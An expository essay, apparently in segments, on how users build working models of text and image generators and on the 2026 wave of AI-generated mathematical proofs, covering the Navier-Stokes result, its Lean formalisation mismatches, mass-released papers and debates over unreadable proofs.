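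A poet could also use the findings without the tools. If the model often picks a line's last word before it starts writing the line, she should get further with a line she dislikes by asking for a different ending than by objecting to a word in the middle. Knowing this would help her understand and steer the model. Experienced users may have discovered it already, and it may not hold for newer models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer and can try out rhymes there.

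A graph would be less useful for judging how good the poem is. It shows which features made "rabbit" more likely, and a weak rhyme could produce a similar graph.

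## How users of text and image generators form working models

Most people who use a text or image generator never see what happens inside it. They build a working model of the system by typing a request, looking at the result and trying again. Researchers have watched job applicants, artists, design students and software developers do this. The users' models are sketchy and often wrong about how the system works, but it is less clear how much harm this does.

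### Guess, compare, revise

Suppose Maya, a designer, needs a book cover. She types "a lighthouse in a storm" into an image generator and gets a lighthouse under a blue sky. She revises her idea of how the program works, guessing that the first few words affect the image most. She types "a storm, with a lighthouse", and dark clouds appear. Maya now has a rule that the weather should go first.

In *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described two points at which this cycle breaks down. The *gulf of execution* is the gap between what a user wants and knowing how to get it. If Maya wants to see the lighthouse from the water but "from the sea" only adds a boat, she doesn't know which words would move the viewpoint. The *gulf of evaluation* is the gap between what the system has done and how well the user can interpret it. When the viewpoint changes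 but the storm disappears, she can't tell whether the program ignored the word "storm", whether other words outweighed it, or whether she was just unlucky.

Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, added a third gulf for language models. A calculator's buttons show everything it can do, but a chatbot offers only an empty text box, so the user has to imagine what the system could do, put her intention into words and anticipate what a good answer would look like. Before Maya thought of a lighthouse, she knew only that the cover should feel lonely. If she had typed "lonely", she would have left nearly everything to the program, but to write more she would have needed to know what she wanted.

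Someone who hires an illustrator has the same difficulty, but an illustrator asks questions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues for addressing this difficulty with both interfaces that let people manipulate things directly instead of describing them and models that better understand what users mean.

### A game with right answers

Maya's rule is hard to check, so a simple word game is a better place to start. In *Passcode*, Gero, Ruis and colleagues describe a game for a person and an AI agent. The giver offers one-word hints about a target word, and the guesser guesses after each one. For example, a player whose target is "butter" might offer "toast", then add "yellow" when the agent guesses "bread". If the agent now guesses "lemon", she may decide that it has forgotten "toast" and try to pack more into each hint.

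*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (2020) examined what players came to believe about the agent. Some people thought aloud while they played, and a larger group played online and then answered a survey. Players who won more often had better estimates of the agent's abilities, according to a shorter version of the study, *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)*.

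A good working model of the agent may help people win, or winning may improve their model by showing them more of what the agent can do. People who are good with words might also be better at giving hints and judging how the agent responds. To find out, researchers would have to give players different beliefs about the agent and see who won.

The study divided players' beliefs into three parts, which *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) summarises as beliefs about the agent's general behaviour, its knowledge of various topics and its behaviour in a single output. In the butter example, "it forgets earlier hints" is about general behaviour, "it doesn't know much about food" is about knowledge, and "it said lemon because lemons are yellow" is about one guess. A player could be right about all three without knowing anything about neural networks.

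*Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) notes that players tended to revise their beliefs when they came across anomalies. Anomalies are easier to recognize in the game, where "lemon" is plainly wrong, than in Maya's image, where a blue sky over the lighthouse is only disappointing.

### Teaching people how a writing assistant works

Rismani and colleagues did change what people believed. They recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and gave each of them up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When a participant pressed the tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the sentence. It used a version of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model. Participants could also type instructions in a separate box to influence its suggestions.

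Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained that a language model generates likely continuations and the program filters them before displaying them. The researchers call a model of how to use the assistant *functional* and a model of how it works *structural*. They had also set up the assistant to put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions.

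The researchers expected people with a structural picture to steer the assistant more and accept fewer flawed suggestions. Viewers of the longer video did score better on questions about the assistant's inner workings. But they requested, accepted and edited suggestions about as often as the other group, and their letters were about equally relevant, clear and well pitched. The only clear difference in quality was that their letters contained more errors, according to the checking program Grammarly. They had also accepted more of the flawed suggestions, relative to the length of their letters.

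Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who feel they understand a tool may trust it too much. The content of the video may also have contributed. Viewers learned that the program filters its suggestions, which sounds like quality control, but the video's listed topics did not include the step that inserted the mistakes. If the video left that step out, the group that watched it had a more detailed picture of the program but was misled about its mistakes.

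The evidence that the explanation did harm is fairly weak, though. If the videos had no effect, a difference in errors this large, in either direction, would arise by chance in about one experiment in 40. But the group that saw the short video also had more native English speakers (16 of 24, compared with 10 of 24 in the group that saw the long one). The researchers found no sign that native language affected how many flawed suggestions people accepted, but Grammarly also counts mistakes in the sentences people write themselves, and native language could easily affect those.

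The result about accepted suggestions came from an exploratory analysis. A related measure, the share of accepted suggestions that were flawed, was inconclusive. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, with errors in 11 per cent of the suggestions the structural group accepted and 22 per cent of those the functional group accepted. This evidence is too weak to show that explanations make people careless. The experiment better supports the conclusion that this explanation did not help much, although most participants noticed that the assistant made mistakes.

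Rismani and colleagues cite an earlier finding that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it when it does something unsafe. A driver who knows that the system follows the car in front can work out that it may speed up when that car turns off. Knowing that a language model produces likely continuations doesn't let a user predict which of five will contain a spelling mistake, so they still have to read them all.

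### Artists who learn by clicking

In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) studied how artists and hobbyists learn to use image generators. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 159 and then observed 17 at work. In the survey, 53 per cent said they preferred to learn from third-party tutorials, such as YouTube videos, and 30 per cent preferred to experiment on their own. The most common reason for avoiding tutorials was jargon. One interviewee, who didn't understand half of the settings, said, "I just type in the box that looks like it's for typing."

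The 17 people in the last study each did four short tasks, such as describing a scene for the program to draw or turning a sketch into a picture. For two tasks they had a comic-style tutorial that explained, without jargon, how the program interprets a prompt, and for the other two they experimented without it.

Before they started, ten of the 17 people agreed that they understood the "inner working mechanism" of these tools. Ten of the 17 gave wrong explanations. Five thought that the program searches for pictures online and combines them, and five thought that it retrieves them from an existing collection. At least three of the people who said they understood the tools were therefore wrong about how they work.

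An image generator normally makes new pictures with a network trained on a huge number of captioned ones. Some users think it works like a search engine, finding existing pictures that match their words. This is a *folk theory*, a simplified explanation that people devise for themselves, and like many folk theories it has some use. It predicts that the program will draw common subjects better than rare ones, which is often true. It also predicts that the same words will find the same picture again, which is usually false.

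When participants were disappointed with a picture, they often blamed their own wording. One said, "It's all about the prompt... not AI, just prompt." This is understandable, since the prompt is the main thing they can change. But no result can count against the belief. If a new wording works, the old one must have been bad, and if it fails, the new one must be bad too. A user who always blames the prompt will be slow to discover that the program can't do what she wants. George Lewis ran a similar risk when he took a clash with Voyager to be his own fault.

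Of the 17 participants, 16 said the tutorial helped them understand how the program made pictures from text, and 15 said the same about pictures made from other images. With the tutorial, participants were also a little more satisfied with their work (3.9 out of 5, against 3.4 without it) and slightly less confused. Liu and colleagues use these ratings as background to the interviews, not as a measure of how well people did.

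Some participants started to explain the results differently. One had believed that a more detailed prompt would always give a more detailed picture. The tutorial taught her that the program may prioritize some words and overlook others, and she used this to explain why it had not zoomed in as instructed. She may have been right, but she was repeating what she had just read and had no way to check it. Another participant concluded that too much information "could overload the AI" and turn a person in the picture into "a mess". That sounds like a new folk theory based on the tutorial.

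Four people resisted the tutorial because they feared it would restrict their creativity. One of them described experimenting as following his "own guidance from inside", but asked when the tutorial would be available so that he could recommend it to newcomers.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People overestimate how well they understand devices much simpler than image generators. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants rated their understanding lower after writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They found that people judged their knowledge of procedures, such as how to cook a dish, much more accurately.

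One reason they gave is that seeing a device work makes up for gaps in a person's knowledge. Someone who watches a zip close sees the teeth lock together and mistakes this for knowing why they lock. Image generators may encourage the same mistake, because when the prompt includes the word "storm" and the picture shows a storm, the connection seems to need no explanation.

Feeling that you understand a system is weak evidence that you do, because a person with the wrong theory can feel the same way. Maya will be just as pleased with her rule if the clouds appeared by chance. People may also be unwilling to admit that they are confused. A participant in the study by Liu and colleagues had to turn a sketch into a picture with a cat in it, and his first few attempts had no cat. He rated himself "not confused", then conceded in the interview that the task had been "a little bit confusing".

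This also casts doubt on the participants' reports that the tutorial helped them understand. A better test would be to show them a long prompt and ask, before they saw any pictures, which details the program would leave out. If those who had read the tutorial predicted this more accurately, they would have learned something about the program.

### Metaphors for a team of agents

Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees for *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*. All of them had built or experimented with multi-agent tools, in which several AI agents with different roles pass work to one another. For example, one agent might summarise a document and another review the summary. Eight of the employees had technical jobs, and the others worked in areas such as design and product management.

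Many participants thought of the agents as a team of specialists, such as a product manager and an engineer, who each contribute their own skills. Others compared the agents to parts of a computer program. One non-technical employee with less than a year's experience compared them to an office with a front and a back room, a building site with a plumber and an electrician, and a personal shopper who consults different shops. Since these last three comparisons came from one person, they may not be widespread.

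The team metaphor suggests that dividing up a job makes it easier. One interviewee said that a smaller task has "a higher chance it can be completed". This is true of each part but not necessarily of the whole job. Suppose a single agent does the whole job correctly 50 per cent of the time. If five agents each do their part correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another, and nobody corrects their mistakes, they will get everything right in 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of cases. If each agent is right only 85 per cent of the time, this drops to about 44 per cent, worse than the single agent.

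The interviewees had seen one agent's error feed into another's work, and had seen agents get stuck repeating the same fruitless exchange until someone noticed. Human specialists would probably have complained sooner. Comparing agents to software is misleading in a different way, because an agent may respond differently each time it gets the same input. One developer nevertheless likened agents to small functions with "a very predictable output".

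So these people knew more about the agents than their metaphors conveyed. They wanted points where a person had to approve the work, and a display of what each agent had passed to the others. Naik and colleagues did not test whether any of the metaphors helped people predict or control the agents, and they studied employees of only one company.

The three recent studies seem to disagree about whether users need to know how a system works. The developers wanted to see the inner workings and most of the artists welcomed an explanation, but the job applicants got little from theirs. The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Naik and colleagues asked people what they wanted, Liu and colleagues mostly asked how they felt, and only Rismani and colleagues checked the quality of the work. The users also had different needs, since a developer who knows which agent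 introduced an error can fix that agent, while an applicant only has to fix the sentence.

The studies agree more on the importance of the interface. The applicants in both groups felt in control because they could choose when to ask for suggestions and whether to accept them. When the artists couldn't interpret a result, they went back to the prompt box. The best players of the word game had a good idea of what the agent could do, which is also what an interface can show most easily.

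### Why a program can seem like a partner

An interface can also affect how intelligent a program seems. In *Understanding User Perceptions, Collaborative Experience and User Engagement*, Rezwana and Maher (2022) asked 38 people to design a chair for gamers and a shopping trolley for the elderly, with sketches from a program called Creative PenPal as inspiration. In one version of the program, participants pressed buttons to request sketches. In the other, a cartoon pencil with a robotic voice introduced itself, asked whether they liked each sketch and looked happy or sad at the answer.

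Neither version used AI. The program picked most of the sketches at random from a prepared collection. When participants asked for a sketch like their own drawing, a hidden person who could see their screen chose one. The participants, who believed they were working with an AI, rated the talking version as more reliable, more personal and more intelligent.

The researchers' companion paper, *Identifying Ethical Issues in AI Partners in Human-AI Co-Creation* (2022), reports that 30 participants said the talking version felt more like a partner. One said it was "more in sync with my thoughts". Most of them also thought the design they had made with it was more creative.

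The two versions weren't quite equal, because the pencil promised not to repeat a sketch that the user disliked. The study also didn't test its voice, text and face separately, so it can't show which of them mattered most. But these differences wouldn't explain why the pencil's sketches should match anyone's thoughts better, since both versions drew on the same kinds of sketches in the same ways. The hidden person, who was the only mind behind the sketches, helped with both versions.

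People sometimes expect human understanding even from a program that doesn't talk. Han, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *When Teams Embrace AI*, asked nine pairs of students and recent graduates to design stage sets inspired by a Dylan Thomas poem. They used the image generator Midjourney and could also use ChatGPT. One pair wanted a rock-and-roll style and typed "Rock", but Midjourney produced a picture of a stone. When they changed the prompt to "Rock music", they got guitars, and they gave up.

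Han and colleagues conclude that the participants treated the program as they would another person, who would have known from the conversation what sort of rock they meant. This is plausible, but the example doesn't prove it, because people also type ambiguous words into search engines. Most participants also called the AI a tool. One said it was a neutral third party and that "we don't need to worry about its feelings".

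People can expect a program to pick up hints as a colleague would, even if they don't believe it has a mind. But Dennett's intentional stance would have misled the pair here, because they would have expected Midjourney to know what they had been talking about. A newer system might avoid this failure by guessing the right meaning or asking.

### Why working models go wrong

Chance is one of the main problems. Suppose an image generator puts clouds in half of its pictures of lighthouses in storms, whatever the order of the words. After Maya gets a blue sky, half of all useless changes to the prompt will appear to work, because the next picture has an even chance of showing clouds. She could test a change by making four pictures with each wording. If word order had no effect, the probability of getting four blue skies with the old wording and four stormy ones with the new would be 0.5⁸, or 1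 in 256. But she needs only one good picture, so she has little reason to make eight.

Some image generators let users fix the *seed*, a number that determines the random noise the picture starts from. Maya could then change the wording while keeping the noise the same, which would make the comparison fairer. She would still have to try several seeds to know whether her rule works in general.

Even a good rule can stop working when the developer changes the model. Liu and colleagues point out that strategies may not transfer from one version to the next, and Rismani and colleagues warn that users' working models can quickly become outdated. If an update isn't announced, Maya may not notice it. She might go on putting the weather first for years after it has stopped making any difference, because most of her images would look fine anyway.

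Users also see too few failures that show which of their beliefs about the system are wrong. Professional Go players studied KataGo for years without coming across the positions that exposed its blind spot. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters may likewise give it only tasks that it does well. When it makes an error, the text may be so fluent that she misses it.

In art, a failure can even be welcome. Midjourney gave one pair in the study by Han and colleagues a picture with a broken moon, which they hadn't asked for. One of them said that people usually imagine the moon as a round, glowing orb, and that the broken one had "changed the atmosphere in a positive way". They included the picture in their final selection. The broken moon seemed to be Midjourney's own idea, and the designer could say why it worked. But it taught the pair little about predicting the program, because they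 liked the picture and had no reason to find out why it differed from their prompt.

The same people may want a program to be both predictable and surprising. Another participant wished for more "aha moments" that went beyond his prompts, and said he wouldn't use the AI if it couldn't provide them. A working model so good that he could foresee every picture would deprive him of these moments.

### When a crude model is enough

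One of the artists Liu and colleagues observed had no interest in how image generators work. "I just use it," she said, and added that knowing the background "doesn't mean you can get better output". People in the cover letter experiment who knew more about the assistant did not write better letters, which gives her some support. Harold Cohen, too, got pictures he was happy to exhibit by running many of AARON's colour scripts and keeping the ones he liked.

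A crude model is often enough when a user can judge the result by looking at it and can try again if it's bad. One of the people Liu and colleagues interviewed used AI to make posters for his coffee shop. He described his method as "all try and fail", but he preferred it to hiring someone. He can see whether a poster is attractive, and his customers never see the ones he throws away, so it doesn't matter much if he thinks the program finds its pictures on the internet.

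Flaws in a user's working model matter more when he wants something that the image generator rarely produces, because he could spend days rewording a prompt that was never going to work. With a better model, he would know when to stop, or when to draw the difficult part himself.

Trial and error works poorly when users can't see the mistakes. An applicant who isn't sure of her English can't tell when a suggestion contains the wrong word. A person using a multi-agent system may see only the final report, not the early error it depends on. These users need a way to check the work, such as a dictionary, a second reader or a record of what each agent did. They also need to know where the system is likely to go wrong, though they may not need to know much about neural networks.

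Some false beliefs about image generators don't affect the images users get. One participant in the study by Liu and colleagues wasn't worried about copyright because they mistakenly assumed that developers train image generators on open-source images. A user could generate thousands of images without seeing one that contradicted this belief.

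## OpenAI's mathematical proofs that experts struggle to read

A proof that runs to hundreds of pages is hard for people to judge, but if it is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check it even if nobody has followed it. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced proofs faster than anyone could read them. Three years earlier, another system had produced mathematics that people could read and quickly learned from.

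### Short programs for the cap set problem

The cap set problem concerns lists of numbers in which each number is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their numbers are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the question is how large it can be. With two positions there are nine lists. The lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 22 would complete a line with 00 and 11, and no cap set of two-position lists has more than four members. With eight positions there are 6,561 lists, and the largest known cap set had 496 members.

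*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reported one with 512. Their system, FunSearch, searched for a program that would build the set. People wrote the part that went through the lists in order of priority and kept each one that didn't complete a line. A language model wrote only the short function that set the priorities. FunSearch ran each function, measured the size of the resulting cap set and showed some of the best functions to the language model, which wrote a new one.

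The researchers could read the winning function. They noticed that a list's priority depended on whether the same number appeared in certain pairs of positions: the second and the last, the third and the second from last, and the fourth and the third from last. If one sets aside the first position, these pairs mirror each other. This suggested a pattern of reflections, which they used to construct the 512 lists by hand. On a related problem, another function revealed a symmetry. Twelve positions fell into four groups of three, and moving the numbers round in a circle within any group left the whole collection unchanged. The researchers then told FunSearch to consider only collections with symmetries of this kind. There were far fewer of these, so it could tackle larger cases, and it improved a long-standing estimate of how fast cap sets grow. (The largest cap set grows by a factor of at least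 2.2202 for each added position, in the long run. The previous figure was 2.2180.)

This passes the test of reuse. A plain list of 512 entries would have been just as correct and just as easy for a computer to check, but the reflections would have been much harder to spot. FunSearch can only build objects, so it couldn't have shown that no larger cap set exists. That requires a proof, and a machine's proof may be far longer than a function.

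### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. With the viscosity set to 1, the main equation is:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = Δu − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is the pressure and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The term Δu represents viscosity, which evens out differences in speed. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

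On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that one of its internal systems had proved that a fluid can speed up without limit in a finite time. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates the theorem. For any viscosity, there is a flow that starts at rest, never exceeds a fixed amount of energy, and speeds up without limit as the time approaches 1. The force that drives it stays smooth throughout. Without that condition the theorem would be unsurprising, because an infinite force could produce an infinite speed.

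The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that Clay's official statement gives four routes to the prize, two of which allow an outside force on the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses such a force and leaves open what happens when nothing pushes the fluid. The company said it did not intend to claim the prize. Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

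About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the agents took 88 hours and wrote around 130 billion tokens, which would have cost roughly $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices. Reading those tokens at a normal speed for eight hours a day would take more than 2,000 years, so a person couldn't follow the process even with a complete record of it.

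The written proof is 166 pages long. James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, told NPR it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Maynard was not neutral about the affair as a whole, since he had signed a statement criticizing the AI companies with other winners of the Fields Medal, a top mathematics prize, 25 in all. But Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, agreed with him about the paper. He said it "is not written for humans" and does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place is used in another. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Neither man doubted that the theorem was true, because OpenAI had also released a version in Lean that compiled, meaning the computer accepted every step.

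### The computer checked a different argument

The Lean version was a poor guarantee that the paper itself was correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a school-level example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They wrote a faulty proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which gives −1 at x = 0, where the original expression gives 1. When they asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, but the argument they had given the model was still wrong.

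They found two such mismatches in the Navier-Stokes proof. One step in the paper has to control a function using its derivatives, which measure how fast it changes. The paper claims that four extra derivatives are enough, while the Lean proof uses five. The numbers differ because both versions add up infinitely many terms, and the Lean version makes them shrink faster than necessary. In the other mismatch, the Lean proof gives a different bound on an effect of the pressure, using a different argument.

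Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, who led the work at the University of Cambridge, thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. This is quite possible, because the system was free to change any step that was awkward to write in Lean. The computer only tests whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the paper. Human mathematicians who formalise a proof also choose more convenient estimates.

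The mismatch still matters to someone trying to learn from the paper. If the computer had checked the argument she is reading, she could assume whenever she got stuck that the step was correct. Instead, she has to consider that the paper may be wrong there. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a list that matches the paper's steps to Lean statements and marks the differences. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a task they show to be harder than some famously unsolvable problems. This rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but people can still compare one paper with one piece of code, as the team did with some help from GPT-6 Astra.

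Even a perfect translation would not have answered Gómez-Serrano's complaint. Lean checks that each step follows from what came before, and it doesn't distinguish the central idea of a proof from routine algebra. A person who understands the proof can tell which steps are central and which could change without breaking it, and can often say whether the theorem would still hold if one of its assumptions changed.

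### A human version in more than 280 pages

Within weeks, specialists had begun to supply what the paper lacked. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, rewrote the first half of the argument in September. Both work at Fudan University in Shanghai. They completed the account in November with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). The two parts together run to more than 280 pages, well over the length of the original, because they spell out calculations and explain how the pieces fit together. From this version one can outline how the proof works:

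1. Take a swirling flow that contracts towards a point. When the time left before the blow-up falls to a hundredth of what it was, the flow shrinks to about a tenth of its width and speeds up slightly more than tenfold.
2. This flow does not quite satisfy the equations. In a ring-shaped region around the axis, it would need an extra push, which also becomes infinite. It can't be part of f, because f has to stay smooth.
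3. Add fast ripples to the flow in that region, so that they supply the missing push.
4. Correct the errors that the ripples introduce, then the smaller errors that the corrections introduce, and so on. What remains in the end is smooth, and becomes the force f.

The third step is possible because the momentum that ripples carry depends on the product of two speeds, which need not average to zero even though the ripples themselves do. Suppose a piece of fluid moves outwards at a speed of 2 while swirling 3 faster than its surroundings, and then moves inwards at 2 while swirling 3 slower. The speeds 2 and −2 average to zero, as do 3 and −3, but the products are 2 × 3 = 6 and (−2) × (−3) = 6, so the ripple carries swirl outwards during both movements.

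Ripples can supply a push only within a certain range of directions, which Lei and Ren call a cone. A ripple twice as strong carries four times as much momentum, but turning it upside down changes nothing, so it can't be made to carry momentum the opposite way. The surrounding flow also limits which ripples can grow before viscosity wipes them out. The contracting flow in the first step must therefore have a missing push that lies inside the cone. This explains a set of odd-looking requirements in the first half of the proof, and is the kind of connection Gómez-Serrano couldn't find in the original.

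Lei and Ren say they make no original mathematical contribution, which seems too modest. In Part I they introduce a simpler model that explains the innermost part of the flow, and in Part II they leave out some intermediate calculations of the pressure. They had to know what those parts were for before they could change them. They also trace the proof to earlier work by mathematicians, who had long used fast ripples to produce a desired average effect in a fluid, though those ripples didn't have to grow and fade as the surrounding flow determines. In Boden's terms, the idea looks combinational.

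Three other specialists used the shape of the flow to prove a new theorem, which is a stronger sign of understanding. OpenAI's flow becomes more and more symmetric about an axis as it blows up at a single isolated point. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) proves that a class of flows of this kind stays smooth if the force is *analytic*. An analytic force is smooth in such a strict sense that its values in any small region determine it everywhere. OpenAI's force is zero outside a limited region but not inside it, so it can't be analytic. A force that is zero everywhere is analytic, so the theorem appears to rule out this kind of blow-up when nothing pushes the fluid.

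So Maynard's remark was right when he made it in September but no longer holds for the leading specialists. It's less clear how much the rewriting helps anyone else. Lei and Ren call their version "readable and accessible", but nobody has reported how well other mathematicians can follow it, and the opening theorem of Part I takes up most of a page.

### Whose ideas did the agents use?

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working towards the same problem using AI tools, including OpenAI's. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released results on related equations. Buckmaster then said publicly that OpenAI had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge. He told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that "they" knew more about the pair's work than they admitted, and said "they" might mean the agents. Some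 of the pair's drafts were in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

OpenAI said that its researchers and agents "did not see any of their work through any means" before its release. It also said it had investigated internally and ruled out any influence from what Buckmaster had typed into Codex, including through training data, Hindustan Times reports. The company does admit that its own attempt was prompted in part by a rumour it heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems.

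The mathematics provides some evidence that the agents did not simply copy a draft, because the central mechanisms look different. According to Lei and Ren, Alpöge and Buckmaster's constructions build up finer and finer layers of ripples, each growing by drawing on the flow already in place. In OpenAI's proof, the ripples supply the push that a collapsing flow lacks. A hint could still have helped the agents by indicating that a smooth outside force was the promising route, although anyone could have guessed this from Clay's rules and from published work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng on forced blow-up in a related equation. It also helps to know that a problem can be solved, and the rumour supplied that.

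Outsiders can't check OpenAI's investigation or Anthropic's denial in the enzyme dispute, because only the company involved can see the training data and the agents' records. OpenAI had asked for a solution to the problem, so even if no draft ever reached the agents, the theorem itself was not an apparent idea of the system's own, though the use of ripples to hold up a collapsing flow probably was.

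### Seven hundred papers in a day

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published work on roughly one in eleven. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, without large numbers of agents working together.

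One 199-page paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a formula called the zeta function equals zero. These points, called zeros, control how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. The interesting zeros all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they are all on the centre line, at ½. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a sliver along each edge, which narrows further up the strip. The paper rules out zeros to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8. Outsiders have repeated the Lean check, and the statement to be proved is only nine lines of code, which leaves little room for it to mean something other than intended.

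Most of the release was harder to assess. Reports differ on how much of it had formal proofs. On 9 October The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quoted The Economist's count of 127 papers with code. The next day Leech and colleagues put the share at 42 per cent, which would be about 156 if they were counting problems. In an October article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that OpenAI claimed to have formalised 300 of the main results. The counts may differ because the sources counted different things (papers, problems or results) and because OpenAI kept adding to the collection. As of 10 October nobody had confirmed in general that the formal statements matched the original problems.

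By then OpenAI had also withdrawn three papers and repaired 14. Lee attributes the withdrawals to an elementary error. Late in the month the blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, counted 719 remaining manuscripts and noted that the three withdrawn ones were among those without Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but only four days had passed, and hardly anyone had read most of the papers.

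OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. It also released what it called reasoning traces for those ten, but Leech and colleagues say these were compressed summaries of the model's attempts. According to thezvi, one line of the prompt told the model to assume that it should resolve the problem even if it was "open". People who want to understand the process have little else to go on, and they learn little about the system's weaknesses from the problems it solved.

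The papers were not much better as explanations of the finished proofs. A senior colleague of Lee's tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". This was one reader's reaction to one paper, but he had good reason to want to follow it.

### A withheld proof, and one that its author can't explain

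On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results, according to Hindustan Times. One extends the Kakeya conjecture from three dimensions to any number. The conjecture is about how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction. Another result disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain problems. OpenAI released the AI's output for both so that experts could begin to work out what it means.

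The company withheld the third proof, which is 1,147 pages long. It concerns another of Clay's problems, which asks for a firm mathematical foundation for Yang-Mills theory, a part of particle physics. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is the first half of the problem. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the manuscript and "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. The review addresses one complaint about October's flood of papers, but everyone else has to take the claim on trust until the committee finishes. Physicists already assume that the theory makes sense, because its predictions match experiments, so a proof would change little unless it taught them something more.

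In November the problem of unread proofs moved to a rival company. Alpöge posted a four-page note on 20 November saying that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof itself is 17 million lines of Lean. A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need almost 600 days to get through it. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, according to Hindustan Times. (A later article in the same newspaper says that nobody outside the team had reported checking the statement, but it doesn't mention the certificate.)

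Alpöge can explain part of it. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied several key steps. He warned that his summary of those steps "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). Harold Cohen had said much the same about his colour algorithm, but he could reread his program in a few minutes.

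On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper in which they claim that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. If they are right, their flow presumably differs in shape from OpenAI's, given the theorem about analytic forces. Nobody can fully check the paper yet, because one step depends on a file of numerical data they have not released.

### Does a proof that nobody understands advance mathematics?

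Many mathematicians think such results miss the point of their subject. Maynard said the Navier-Stokes problem "wasn't about only answering this problem, it was about the human understanding behind it". Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, argues that people pose problems for the sake of the tools and detours they will find on the way, and that AI models "just skip to the end" (quoted in The Week). The Association for Human Mathematics called the October release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, shared the statement.

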